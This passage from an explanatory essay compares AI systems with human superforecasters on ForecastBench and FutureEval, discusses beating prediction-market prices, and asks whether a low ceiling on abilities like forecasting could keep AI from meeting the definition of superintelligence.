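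In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute acknowledged this and planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

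Beating the market is a higher standard. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed the results of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench up to August. On questions with a market price, no human or AI forecaster reliably beat that price.

The most direct comparison has people and AI systems forecast the same events before they happen. This prevents information about the outcome from leaking into the system, a common flaw in tests on past events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals individually beat every AI system.

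These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction so far, but they also fit the opposite view, because both predict that the gap would first shrink to almost nothing. The next few seasons will be more informative than the last few, since AI scores should level off at about the human level if people are near the limit and soon pull ahead if they aren't.

Even a slight lead in forecasting accuracy could be valuable. In the example above, suppose the market puts the chance at 60 per cent, so a contract costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens. A trader who knows the true chance is 70 per cent makes an average profit of 10 cents on each contract, or 17 per cent, although the two forecasts' scores differ by only 0.01. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months.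 This is weak evidence, because people whose systems lost money have less reason to tell such stories.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman extend the argument to leadership. According to AI Impacts, they hold that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, where detailed prediction is impossible. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that leaders may also need other qualities, such as charisma. It thinks the argument shows that a superintelligence's advantage in such jobs would be smaller than one might expect, but not that it would be close to zero.

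### How near the ceiling would have to be

Any upper limit on intelligence rules out unlimited growth, but only a limit near the human level would prevent superintelligence. Suppose the growth rate of AI's ability falls in proportion to the share of the limit it has reached. If the limit is 1,000 times human ability, a system 100 times as capable as a person still grows at 90 per cent of the full rate. If the limit is twice human ability, the growth rate has already halved by the time AI matches people.

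Genewein and colleagues expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, but say that nobody knows where it will flatten. In chess and Go, it was possible to play far better than the best humans, and the physical limits on computing appear to be far away. Forecasting is the best current candidate for a field with a low ceiling, but a machine that was no better than people at predicting elections could still be far better at physics, engineering or AI research.

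Low limits on performance in some tasks create a problem for the definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to far exceed people in virtually all domains. No system can far exceed people at noughts and crosses, and perhaps none can at forecasting elections. If many important tasks are like these, a machine could far exceed people wherever that is possible and still not meet the definition.
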